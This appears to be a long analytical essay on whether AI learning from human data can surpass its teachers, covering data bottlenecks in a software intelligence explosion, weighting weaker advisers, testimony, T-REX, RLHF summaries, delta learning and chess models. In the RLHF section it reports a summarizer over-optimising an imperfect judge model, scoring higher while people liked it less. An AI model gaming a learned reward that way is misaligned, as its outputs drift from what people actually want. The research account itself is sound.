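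Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that predictors are poorly suited to discoveries like general relativity, because finding patterns in data can't explain discoveries for which there was little data. Einstein had to propose a new explanation before he could work out what followed from it. Kepler, by contrast, had Brahe's journals, which held many observations of the planetary motion he went on to explain. Learning to predict human records therefore seems more likely to lead to discoveries like Kepler's than to ones like Einstein's.

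### What a further gain costs

The Brahe argument refutes the claim that a model can never surpass the people whose writing it learns to predict. But it doesn't rule out a slowdown near human level, which is all that Cotton-Barratt and the soft-cap argument predict. The two sides disagree about how much data and computing power each further gain would take, and how long developers would need to supply them.

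The amount of data a network needs can depend heavily on details unrelated to the difficulty of the subject. In a simplified version of the orbit task, Liu and colleagues measured how much data a network needed to learn which positions are close together. Their results imply that if positions were recorded using ten times as many bins, the network would need about 14 times as much data to learn this equally well, even though the motion would be the same.

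## The case for a delay without a stop

A third view is that AI can pass human level, and that progress will keep speeding up even though each step beyond that level will be harder. Forethought made the fullest case for this view in its essay on data bottlenecks, published on 8 September 2026. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, makes much the same case in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

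The essay is about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research, the software they write makes them better researchers, and progress accelerates even though computing hardware barely grows. Forethought expects AI development to go through three phases. Companies first scale up their models until AI matches people at AI research, then the explosion takes place inside a data centre, and finally AI learns the many other jobs in the economy. A shortage of data could significantly delay the first phase, because there is plenty of code to learn from but little that shows how a good researcher chooses an experiment. In the second phase, when AI surpasses its teachers, Forethought expects a shortage of data to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. The author would be surprised if this made the explosion take more than twice as long.

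### Quantity, quality and coverage

Developers can run short of data in quantity, quality or coverage. If they lack quantity, they need more of what they already have, such as extra Wikipedia articles or programming exercises of the same difficulty. If they lack quality, they need better examples of the same skills, such as an expert's worked solutions to harder mathematics problems. If they lack coverage, they need examples of skills that are missing from their data altogether. A collection of finished spreadsheets, for instance, doesn't show how anyone built them.

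Forethought isn't worried about the quantity of training data. AI companies have relied on exponentially growing amounts of it, and they can't keep that up during an explosion. But forecasts of an explosion extrapolate software progress, which means getting the same abilities from less computing power and less data. Researchers need to run more and more experiments, but they can reuse the same data.

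This answers the worry about quantity but doesn't settle where past software progress came from. If much of that progress came from better data, it may have depended on people who could supply the data.

### The human-quality ceiling

The human-quality ceiling is the quality of the best training data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have made. It lies above a skilled undergraduate's demonstrations and below those a future superintelligence would give. Developers have been moving towards the ceiling for years, first by filtering out bad text and then by hiring experts. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for its AI to learn from.

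Once AI surpasses its human teachers, it would have to make its own training data, for example by thinking about each demonstration for much longer than usual, or by designing practice tasks that teach it to write better software than any person has written. Forethought expects this to be harder than paying a human expert, such as a banker, for demonstrations.

The ceiling isn't a hard limit, because people can set problems they can't solve, as long as they can recognise a correct answer. When an AI solves one of these problems, its solution is a better demonstration than any person could have given. Human experts already design such tasks, which is why Forethought expects data quality to keep improving above the ceiling, but more slowly.

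The essay admits that the idea is vague. A developer can ask a model to build a more complicated version of a program that people wrote, and it is unclear how far this can go before the data no longer count as easily derived from human work. If simple variations can take a model well beyond the experts, passing the ceiling will make little difference. Forethought also notes that data in many areas are already close to the ceiling, so if progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

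### The paradigm tax

The other problem is coverage. Forethought dates the start of the explosion to the point where a company would make about as much research progress using only AI as using only people. It expects AI at that point to be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than human researchers, but worse at learning new things from a few examples. Today's language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime.

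Models work so well with the transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that explain or use it. When an AI invents a replacement, none of this material will exist for the new technique. The AI might then be worse at research with its own invention than it was with the transformer, and could even fall back below human level. Forethought calls this drop in ability the paradigm tax.

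The AI could write papers about its invention for the next model to train on, but the model would need far more examples than a handful of papers could provide. The AI would have to write something closer to the whole collection of tutorials and programs, and models often learn less from AI-written text than from human text. Companies could have the AI write that much anyway, or look for training methods that need fewer examples. They could also avoid the extra work by keeping to familiar techniques, but then they would miss out on better ones.

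Human researchers face a similar disadvantage, since nobody has ten years' experience with a technique invented last month. The essay credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the point that AI may eventually adapt to new techniques much better than people do. It could read everything about a new technique and practise it across thousands of copies at once.

A reader of the essay raised a more serious difficulty. Good researchers have a sense of which experiments are worth running, and they have to update it from limited experience as the field changes. The reader suspects that an explosion would be difficult or impossible until AI can learn from about as few examples as a person. If so, learning efficiency would determine whether the explosion could start at all, rather than how much it slowed down. Forethought answers that AI can reach parity earlier by making up for this weakness with other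 strengths, such as constant testing and very long reasoning.

### Returns to software research

Progress accelerates if each step takes less time than the one before. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) measures this with r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times AI software doubles in effectiveness each time the total research effort so far doubles.

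Suppose a computer runs one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same computer can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half. Each doubling needs 50% more work than the last but has twice as many researchers, so it takes 75% as long. If the second doubling had needed six papers instead, it would have taken three months, and progress would have slowed.

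In general, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. In the example where progress speeds up, r is about 1.7. When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. When r is 0.7, each takes about 35% longer than the last.

Nobody knows whether r is above 1 for the systems that matter. Forethought's report cites estimates of 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4) and 0.8 for computer chess. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), found that estimates for language models also fall on both sides of 1. They then accounted for researchers' need for experimental computing power, which hardly grows in this scenario. That cut their estimates to about a third, all below 1.

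Forethought's argument about data is therefore conditional. If progress would otherwise have accelerated, it says, then losing human data won't prevent that.

### Constant and growing handicaps

Suppose that with no shortage of data, the first step beyond human level would take 12 months and each later step would take 75% as long as the one before it, so the second would take 9 months and the third 6.75. The total would never exceed 48 months, however many steps there were. Now suppose that the loss of human data makes each step take longer by some factor, called the handicap here.

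| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Length of each step relative to the last | Total for all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 9 | 6.75 | 5.1 | 0.75 | 48 months |
| Always 1.5 | 18 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 0.75 | 72 months |
| Starts at 1.5 and grows by 20% a step | 18 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 13.1 | 0.9 | 180 months |
| Starts at 1.5 and grows by 50% a step | 18 | 20.3 | 22.8 | 25.6 | 1.125 | No limit |

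The second row is Forethought's position. Every step takes 50% longer, but each is still shorter than the one before. In the essay's example, a bottleneck lengthens the first step from 4 months to 6 and the second from 1 month to 1.5. A constant handicap leaves r unchanged. In the last row, the handicap grows faster than the steps would otherwise have shrunk, so progress slows. If each step is one doubling of software, this handicap halves r, from about 1.7 to 0.85.

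In this example, a growing handicap stops progress from accelerating only if it grows by more than a third at each step. In the third row it grows more slowly, so progress still speeds up, but the whole process takes almost four times as long as it would without a handicap. For the total to stay within twice the original 48 months, a handicap that starts at 1.5 could grow by only about 8% a step. Forethought's prediction of a short delay is therefore easier to overturn than its prediction of continued acceleration.

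The margin also depends on r. If r is 1.4, as in the estimate for image recognition, a handicap that grows by more than about 22% per step would make progress slow down. If r is only just above 1, almost any growth in the handicap would.

Some delays add a fixed amount of time to each step instead of multiplying the step's length. If every step also needed three months to collect new data, the steps in the example would take 15, 12, 9.75 and 8.1 months. They would keep getting shorter, but none could take less than three months, so there would be no explosion in the usual sense.

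Even a constant handicap could look like a growing one at first. If the handicap appeared between the first and second steps, the first would take 12 months and the second 13.5, so progress would seem to be slowing down. Observers would not see that progress was accelerating again until the third step, which would take about 10 months.

### Why the handicap might stay the same

Forethought expects the lack of human data to be a roughly constant handicap once AI surpasses people. Whether an AI is slightly or far better than people, it can't learn its next improvement from them, and Forethought sees no reason why this should hinder the far better AI more.

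Losing human data might even make progress accelerate more. If data quality has been getting harder to improve for years as it approached the ceiling, that difficulty has already slowed the progress from which forecasters estimate r. Above the ceiling, the difficulty would stop increasing, so r could be higher than they expected. Forethought considers this less likely because it sees a sharp difference between collecting data from experts and making new data from scratch.

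The paradigm tax could also disappear. If AI developed training methods that let models master an unfamiliar idea from a few examples, later inventions would no longer need a large collection of explanations. In the example above, a handicap of 1.5 that affected only the first two steps would add 10.5 months in total.

### Why it might grow

The case for a constant handicap rests on human data being equally absent from every later step, but the data AI makes to replace them may not be equally hard to produce each time. An AI has to invent suitable problems, attempt them and check the results, and any of these tasks could get harder as its abilities grow. The existing estimates of r can't settle whether they will, because they come from a period when people could still supply and check the data.

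Human help may also fade gradually. People can check some work that they couldn't have done, and Forethought expects experts to remain useful until fairly deep into the explosion. They would probably help less as the work moved further beyond them. Human writing about the transformer might still be useful for understanding a modified transformer, but not for a completely different design. The handicap would then grow for several steps and level off once the AI got no more help from people. Progress might slow while the handicap grew and accelerate again afterwards.

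The difficulty of checking need not level off in the same way. Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutskever, debated this with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in the August 2026 episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. An AI can quickly test whether a change makes a small model train faster. Patel argued that learning to make discoveries like scaling laws (which describe how a model improves with more computing power and data) would take much longer, because their value only becomes clear after a lot of further work. He also expected the easy discoveries to be gone by 2030, leaving problems more like those at the frontier of mathematics.

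Greenblatt replied that machine learning is a shallower subject than mathematics. Improvements usually add up without interfering with each other, and a researcher trying to double training speed can tell when they are halfway there, while a mathematician often can't tell how close they are to a proof. An AI can also practise on small models, and he expected most of what it learns to carry over to large ones. But he thought the largest experiments could be a bottleneck, because a company can afford only a few of them and their results are hard to predict from smaller tests.

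One of his solutions is to train smaller models, which gives researchers more attempts but lowers performance somewhat. This handicap stays constant if companies take it on only once, but it could grow if the experiments that matter keep getting larger. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from limited data that a software explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. It is unclear whether they do. If so, the shortage of computing power would make the results of AI research harder to check in the same way.

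Other sceptics expect delays from outside the data centre. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, told Transformer that much of the data AI would need doesn't exist yet. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described what they were doing, he thought collecting enough data to begin would take months, and the first attempt to use it would fail. He expects problems like these to lengthen the process by several years. Such delays are closer to the fixed delay of three months than to a handicap that multiplies.

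Forethought replies that during the explosion AI only has to get better at AI research, and an AI company can observe that directly. The company could see where its systems go wrong and create data to fix the problem. This is a good answer for writing and testing software, but it is weaker if better AI research requires knowledge of chips or of how to manage a large organisation, as Reed believes.

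### How much past progress came from data

Forecasters estimate r from past software progress, so it matters how much of that progress came from better data. Forethought accepts that forecasts of an explosion, including the author's own, have been too aggressive if better data produced much of that progress and improving data gets harder above the ceiling.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Jerry Han measured how much data contributed to progress in pretraining. They took one published training method and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained language models with combinations of the two, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 method to the 2025 method cut it by a factor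 of 3.7. Data therefore accounted for about two thirds of the doublings in efficiency.

The experiment's largest models used about a 30,000th of the computing power that went into GPT-3, so the result may not hold at larger scales. A large model can learn from nearly everything, including bad text that would waste a small model's limited capacity. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, which has produced many of the gains of the past two years.

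Most of the collections were also different selections from the same crawl of the web. The experiment therefore measured how much better researchers had become at choosing text, with no contribution from experts hired to write new examples. Greenblatt considers this ordinary research, which an AI could do by training small models on different selections and comparing them. He may be right that automation would speed it up, but choosing text can't raise its quality above the human ceiling. The gains from choosing the best parts of a fixed stock are also limited, so an AI that worked faster would run out of improvements sooner.

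Patel thinks the data that companies buy from experts also matter a great deal. Greenblatt doubts it, because he estimates that companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing power as on the data. Patel answered that oil is only 1.5% of the economy, yet the economy would stop without it. Spending alone can't settle this, because it shows how much companies use at current prices, not how well they could manage without the data.

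In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge also argues from experience in the field that better data had a far larger effect than most of the recent changes to algorithms. His main exceptions are reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and an extra stage of training between the base model and fine-tuning, and he notes that both depend heavily on data.

A competing explanation is that some inventions become more valuable as models grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network. At a small scale, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computing power as the transformer to do equally well. With 30 times as much computing power, that ratio rose to 26. A simple extrapolation to about a third of the computing power used to train GPT-3 gives a ratio of more than 20,000, but the experiments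 used at most a 100,000th of that much computing power. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a series of new ideas may have come from using a few old ones at a larger scale.

Ho reviewed this evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and concluded that better data and larger scale were both important. His best guess is that the computing power needed for a given ability falls about tenfold each year, though the true factor could easily be anywhere from 2 to 50. Gains that depend on scale make an explosion less likely, because computing power barely grows during one. Gains from data could make an explosion more or less likely. They will be harder to repeat above human level if they depended on people, but Ho suggests that AI might be able to drive an explosion if it can create good practice tasks for itself.

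### Human data in forecasting models

The main quantitative models don't separate progress that relied on human data from progress that didn't. Forethought's 2025 report counts better data as one kind of software improvement, so its estimates of r assume that data will keep improving with research effort as before. The *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) similarly assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, moved his median forecast for when AI will automate research from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and for data bottlenecks it leaves out. He guessed that including data would lengthen the forecast only "a bit". He made no similar allowance for data when he estimated how fast progress would be after research is automated.

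*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, suggests data requirements as a future addition for the period before AI reaches human-level performance. This would leave out the period when the human-quality ceiling matters.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts a shortage of suitable text first among the bottlenecks it discusses, and notes that models trained naively on their own output can stop improving or get worse. It suggests that conversations with users, simulations and reinforcement learning could supply new data, but does not forecast how long that would take.

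*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) comes closer to addressing the dispute because it adds data as a separate input to a mathematical model of AI progress. In that model, whether a shortage of data holds AI back depends on how easily other inputs, such as computing power, can make up for it. To test Forethought's argument, a model of this kind would need to specify how much harder it becomes to produce data when AI passes human experts, and how much harder it gets with each step after that.

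## What a better learner can take from a weaker teacher

People who are worse than an AI at a task may still catch a few of its mistakes, tell it something it has not observed, or recognise which of its attempts is best. Their corrections become less useful as the AI improves, but their observations and preferences can stay useful for much longer.

### When weaker advisers should change the answer

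Suppose a learner has answered a yes-or-no question and several less able teachers disagree with it. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, worked out how a group of people with the same goal but different abilities should decide. One of their examples is a firm run by the heads of production, marketing and personnel. Each person's vote gets a weight proportional to

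ln(p/(1 − p))

where p is the chance that the person is right, and the group picks the answer with the larger total.

The rule multiplies odds. If two answers are equally likely at first, a vote from an adviser who is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds on the answer they chose by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. If the advisers make their mistakes independently, multiplying these factors, or equivalently adding their logarithms, combines their votes correctly.

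A learner who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and a teacher who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. If one teacher disagrees, the learner should keep its answer, but its confidence should fall from 90% to 79%. Two dissenting teachers have a combined weight of 1.69, which is still less than the learner's. Three have 2.54, so the learner should switch to their answer, which is right about 58.5% of the time in such cases.

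All three teachers disagree with the learner on only about 6% of questions, so following the rule raises its accuracy slightly, from 90% to 91%. A larger group can help much more, since eleven independent teachers deciding by majority would be right 92% of the time even without the learner. A model trained to imitate many people may do some of this averaging internally.

But teachers' mistakes are rarely independent. If the three teachers copied one another, they count as one adviser, and when they disagree with the learner they are right only about 21% of the time. If they copy on more than about 5% of questions, and the learner can't tell which ones, it should keep its own answer. The threshold is this low because three independent teachers are all wrong on only 2.7% of questions, whereas three who share one answer are all wrong on 30%. Nitzan and Paroush later examined groups whose members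 don't decide independently, in *The significance of independent decisions*.

People who read the same textbook often make the same mistakes, and so do models trained on the same web pages. A learner that got its beliefs from its teachers may also share their mistakes, so they may not disagree with it when it is wrong.

### Knowing when to listen

The learner can get more from a weak teacher if it knows which of its own answers are doubtful. Suppose its 90% average comes from being right 98.75% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 55% of the time on the rest. It should then defer on the harder questions to a single teacher who is right 70% of the time on every question. That raises the learner's accuracy to 93%, which is higher than it reached with three teachers when it treated all questions alike.

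In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions from BrainBench, the test of telling real neuroscience findings from altered ones. They combined 503 judgements by human experts with those of three language models, each more accurate than the experts, and weighted each judgement according to how confident the person or model was. Adding a human improved every possible team of models, but no longer helped reliably when the researchers ignored confidence.

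It also helped that the experts and the models found different questions hard. The models were more like each other than like the experts, so an expert could catch mistakes that a second model would repeat.

Yáñez and colleagues avoided the strongest models and chose questions on which the gap between people and models was fairly small. They expected a model much better than people to gain less from human help, and a model that was never wrong would gain nothing. Their models, from Meta's Llama 2 family, are now far behind the best.

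They could set the weights because they had questions with known answers. A learner that has surpassed its teachers may have no such questions. If it treats its own answers as correct, a teacher who is right 70% of the time will agree with it on only 66% of questions. The learner would then give each teacher a weight of about 0.66, and three dissenters would have a total weight of 1.99, too little to change its mind. It would reject good advice because it had counted its own mistakes as correct answers. A strong model trained on a weaker one's labels faces a similar problem, although it can sometimes learn which labels to distrust.

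### Facts the learner has not observed

Philosophers widely agree that when two people disagree, the one in the better position to know should keep their view and the other should revise theirs. Someone can be in a better position because they have better evidence or because they are more able, so a learner might rightly overrule a teacher about physics and defer to the same teacher about what happened in the next room.

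The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two views on when to believe a speaker. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs an independent reason to think the speaker is reliable, while non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is a reason to doubt it. Critics of reductionism reply that nobody has time to check more than a few of the things they have been told. Critics of non-reductionism say that it would justify believing a random blogger.

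Some philosophers have argued that a speaker can't pass on knowledge they don't have. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample is a teacher called Stella, who rejects evolution because of her religious faith. Stella accepts that the scientific evidence is against her and thinks she should teach what it supports. She prepares careful notes from reliable books and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her pupils believe her and seem to know this, although Stella doesn't know it herself because she doesn't believe it.

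One reply is that the biologists whose work Stella read had the knowledge, so it still came from someone earlier in the chain. *On Testimony and Transmission* (Carter and Nickel, 2014) answers with a case in which nobody earlier in the chain has the knowledge. Three devout physicists expect an experiment to show that a certain particle doesn't exist. One of them observes the particle and writes a paper, and the other two repeat the experiment and approve the paper for publication. None of them believes the result, because it contradicts their religion. Stella teaches it to her class anyway, and the pupils come to know that the particle exists.

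Lackey concludes in *Learning from Words* that learning from a speaker depends on whether the speaker's words are reliable, and Zimmerman (2008), in a review of the same title, finds her argument successful. Her view suits a learner that surpasses its teachers, because it implies that the teachers' beliefs don't limit what the learner can learn from them.

However, the learner has to be able to tell which statements are reliable. The philosopher Robert Audi objected to cases like Stella's, arguing that a teacher who would teach whatever her school required isn't a safe source, even when she happens to be right. If the pupils also know that the school checks its lessons, they are relying on more than her word. A learner can avoid the dispute over what counts as testimony, but it still has to find out how its teachers came to write what they did.

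Cunningham thinks language models work as well as they do because people mostly write about things they know. If one person has measured a tower at 60 metres and another who has never seen it guesses 80, a model that learns the average will output 70, which is less accurate than the measurement alone. Teachers are therefore more useful when they keep to what they have observed.

### Working out what a clumsy player wants

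A learner can also discover a goal from someone who is bad at achieving it. If you watch a beginner play a video game, you may see what they are trying to do and then do it better. Older methods of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour, couldn't easily do this. They looked for a goal that made the demonstrations look nearly perfect, so a learner that pursued it copied the beginner's mistakes.

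Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, avoided this by ranking the demonstrations from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, trains a network to give a score to each moment of play and adds up the scores over a stretch of the game. If two stretches, A and B, have totals S_A and S_B, the network's probability that B comes from the better demonstration is

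e^(S_B) / (e^(S_A) + e^(S_B))

With totals of 1 and 3, for example, the network assigns an 88% probability to B being better. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the rankings. A second program then practises the game, using the learned score in place of the real one.

The team tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 poor demonstrations of each from a partly trained game-playing program. They hid the game's score from the network. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and scored more than twice as high as it in four. A method that imitated the demonstrations directly did worse than the average demonstration in all eight.

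| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Direct imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |

T-REX scored nothing in Hero, probably because the learned score was a poor guide to better play. In Pong it came to favour long games with no clear winner. In another game it did very well by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick absent from the demonstrations. But the learned score matched the real one poorly there, so the success is weak evidence that the network had learned the goal.

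T-REX could learn from imperfect rankings. When the team asked people online to compare the demonstrations, 63% to 88% of the resulting rankings were correct, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In a simulated robot task, it tolerated errors in about 15% of the comparisons. It also learned useful scores when the team ranked demonstrations only by the order in which the demonstrator produced them, assuming that the demonstrator was improving.

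These games are simple by today's standards, and the teachers supplied only part of what T-REX needed. It learned what to aim for from the rankings, but it learned to play well by practising for 50 million frames. A weak teacher can set the goal for a much stronger learner only if the learner has another way to acquire the skill.

### Judging work one could not produce

People can often judge work better than they can explain their judgements. Cunningham calls the knowledge behind these judgements tacit knowledge, and argues that a model trained to predict the judgements can use it better than the people can.

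Suppose bright colours add 3 points to a poster's appeal, a face adds 2, and a long slogan subtracts 2. A designer rates every poster accurately on sight, but when asked what makes a good one, she says that a long slogan adds a point. She would therefore design a poster with all three features, which scores 3. A model that learned only from her ratings, if it had enough of them, could leave out the slogan and score 5, making a better poster than hers.

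Cunningham's main evidence is an experiment in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), in which people preferred a model's summaries to human ones 70% of the time. The researchers collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and used them for reinforcement learning from human feedback, with one model judging summaries and another writing them.

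People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model about ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements, it was 70%, or about 65% after adjusting for its summaries' greater length.

This is good evidence that learning from judgements can beat imitation. It is weaker evidence that the model surpassed the people who judged it, because the human summaries were short notes that Reddit users had added to their own posts. The team didn't have the money or time to collect a comparable set of careful summaries.

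The experiment also showed that a learner can get worse by relying too heavily on an imperfect judge. Light training improved the summaries, but with more training people liked them less even as the judge model's scores kept rising. Eventually, the summaries it scored higher tended to be the ones people liked less. One of its faults was a bias toward longer summaries. When somebody had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the judge model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

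To limit the damage, Stiennon and colleagues trained the summarising model on

R = r − β log(π/π₀)

where r is the judge's score, π is the probability that the model now gives to the summary, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of summary that the judge has seen people rate. It also limits how far the model can improve, since a summary much better than any the judge has seen would be just as unfamiliar as a bad one that fools it.

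### Learning from the difference between two weak teachers

More recent work has found that a model can improve by comparing two teachers that are both worse than it is. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) used preference tuning, which trains a model to make one answer more likely and another less likely. The first experiment counted bold headings in the answers of a small Llama model, which used about 6 per answer. When trained to imitate answers with 3 headings, the model used about 4. When trained to prefer answers with 3 headings to answers with 2, it used 81 and turned nearly every word into a heading.

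The model had learned a direction, "more headings", and followed it far beyond either example. This is useful if the direction is "more accurate". Geng and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 57.2 on 11 tests. They trained it to prefer answers from a model that averaged 45.8 over answers from one that averaged 34.3, and its average rose to 59.3. With a better pair of teachers, averaging 57.5 and 45.8, it reached 63.4, about the same as with training data from much larger models. In a separate test, training a Llama model to imitate weak models' answers lowered its average from 63.9 to 56.1, while training it to prefer those answers over worse ones raised its average to 64.5.

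They also proved that this can work in a simple mathematical model, where each learner or teacher is a direction in space and its accuracy depends on its angle to the correct direction. Two weak teachers may both point the wrong way, but if one is better than the other, the difference between them points at least partly the right way. The strength of this signal is

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²)

where α_c, α_r and α₀ are the cosines of the angles between the correct direction and the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. The student improves if the signal outweighs the interference from the teachers' own errors.

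The last factor shrinks as the student gets better. If the student's accuracy rises from about 86% to about 95%, the signal from the same two teachers falls to roughly a tenth of what it was, while the interference may fall only to about a third. In this simple model, teachers who stay the same become less useful as the student improves. For this kind of help, the pattern is closer to the growing handicap than to the constant one that Forethought expects.

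Other researchers have since used the method on harder tasks. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on training open language models, describes applying it to answers that were no longer worth imitating. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that training a stronger model to prefer a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning to a 3-billion-parameter model's helped it about as much as training on pairs of answers from DeepSeek's R1 that a checker had marked right or wrong. Even pairs in which both answers were wrong raised its mathematics score slightly, from about 71.1% to 71.9%, possibly because one wrong answer can still contain better reasoning than the other.

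The method doesn't always work. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), one pair of weak teachers lowered a stronger model's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found more generally that if the same two teachers supply every pair of answers, the student can learn to tell them apart by style. Suppose the better teacher uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the worse one in 30%. Choosing the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, would pick the better teacher's answer 75% of the time. The student may then learn to use bullet points instead of learning to be right, and more examples from the same two teachers won't correct this.

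Curci and colleagues found that training a small language model on data from many models, ranked by a judge, raised its average score by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of teachers left it almost unchanged. This conflicts with the gains Geng and colleagues got from single pairs on two other models, and it isn't clear which result is more typical. Using more teachers partly solved the problem with single pairs for most of the models Curci and colleagues tested, even without a judge, because no single habit of style then distinguished the better answer every time.

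## Can an imitator beat everyone it imitates?

A model trained only to imitate can sometimes beat all of its teachers, because it learns from many of them at once and doesn't have to answer as any one of them would. It can do this even though, unlike a model trained with preference tuning, it isn't shown which of two answers is better.

### The average of the experts

Zhang and colleagues treat each expert as a function fᵢ that gives a probability to every possible answer to a question. In chess, the question is the game so far and the answer is the next move. Each answer earns a reward, and R(f) is the average reward that f earns on a set of test questions. In the training data, one of the k experts, chosen at random, answers each question. A model f̂ trained on these answers achieves transcendence if

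R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the model gives each answer the probability that a randomly chosen expert would give it. It then earns the average of what the experts earn:

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

If three players find the best move in 40%, 50% and 60% of positions, an imitator that copies each of them equally often finds it in 50%. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the imitator can't beat the best player, however much data it has.

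### Choosing the most probable answer

A model doesn't have to answer in proportion to its probabilities. Developers can set a temperature τ, so that the model picks an answer of probability p with a chance proportional to

p^(1/τ)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In low-temperature sampling, the temperature is close to zero and the model gives its most probable answer almost every time. This works like a vote among the experts in which the most popular answer wins.

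In one hypothetical chess position, players find the best move half the time and spread their errors evenly over five other moves. In another, 40% find the best move and 60% make the same blunder. A model that copied these players perfectly would play as follows.

| Temperature | Finds the best move when errors are scattered | Finds the best move when 60% share a blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
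| 0.5 | 83% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The best move can win a vote without a majority if it gets more votes than any other move. Suppose two players each choose the best move 40% of the time, but the first chooses blunder A the other 60% of the time and the second chooses blunder B. Both players usually blunder, but their combined votes are 40% for the best move and 30% for each blunder, so a model that picks the move with the most votes is always right.

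Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can surpass its teacher even when it learns from a single expert, if that expert knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random, because the random picks never make another answer more common than the best one. They also prove that a low enough temperature lets a model surpass the best expert exactly when always giving the most common answer would. So whether an imitator can surpass its teachers this way depends on what kind of mistakes they make.

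### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested this on about a billion games played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained separate models, each with about 50 million parameters, on games between players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, 100 at each of three levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

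At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained only on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95% against them, so the model trained on the weakest players was far better than any of those players. As the theory predicts, the models outplayed the players in their data only at low temperatures. The study was inspired by an earlier chess model, Maia 1, which was trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 and also plays at about 1500.

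Most of the improvement came from a few positions. The team used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move made by the model trained on the weakest players. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%.

Avoiding rare blunders matters more over a long task. A player who blunders on 5% of moves gets through a 40-move game without a blunder only 13% of the time. If different players blunder in different positions, a model that follows the vote can avoid blunders in every game. Each of its moves is one an ordinary player might make, but few ordinary players make 40 such moves in a row. The same would apply to a long calculation or computer program.

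### Why the 1500 model stopped

The model trained only on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data were not diverse enough. A player rated 1000 may differ from one rated 1500 mainly by making more random mistakes, but more than that separates 1500 from 2000. A player rated 2000 may understand things that nobody rated 1500 does, and a vote among weaker players can't supply that understanding.

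To measure diversity, the team used the entropy of the moves that players chose in a position, divided by its highest possible value:

−Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

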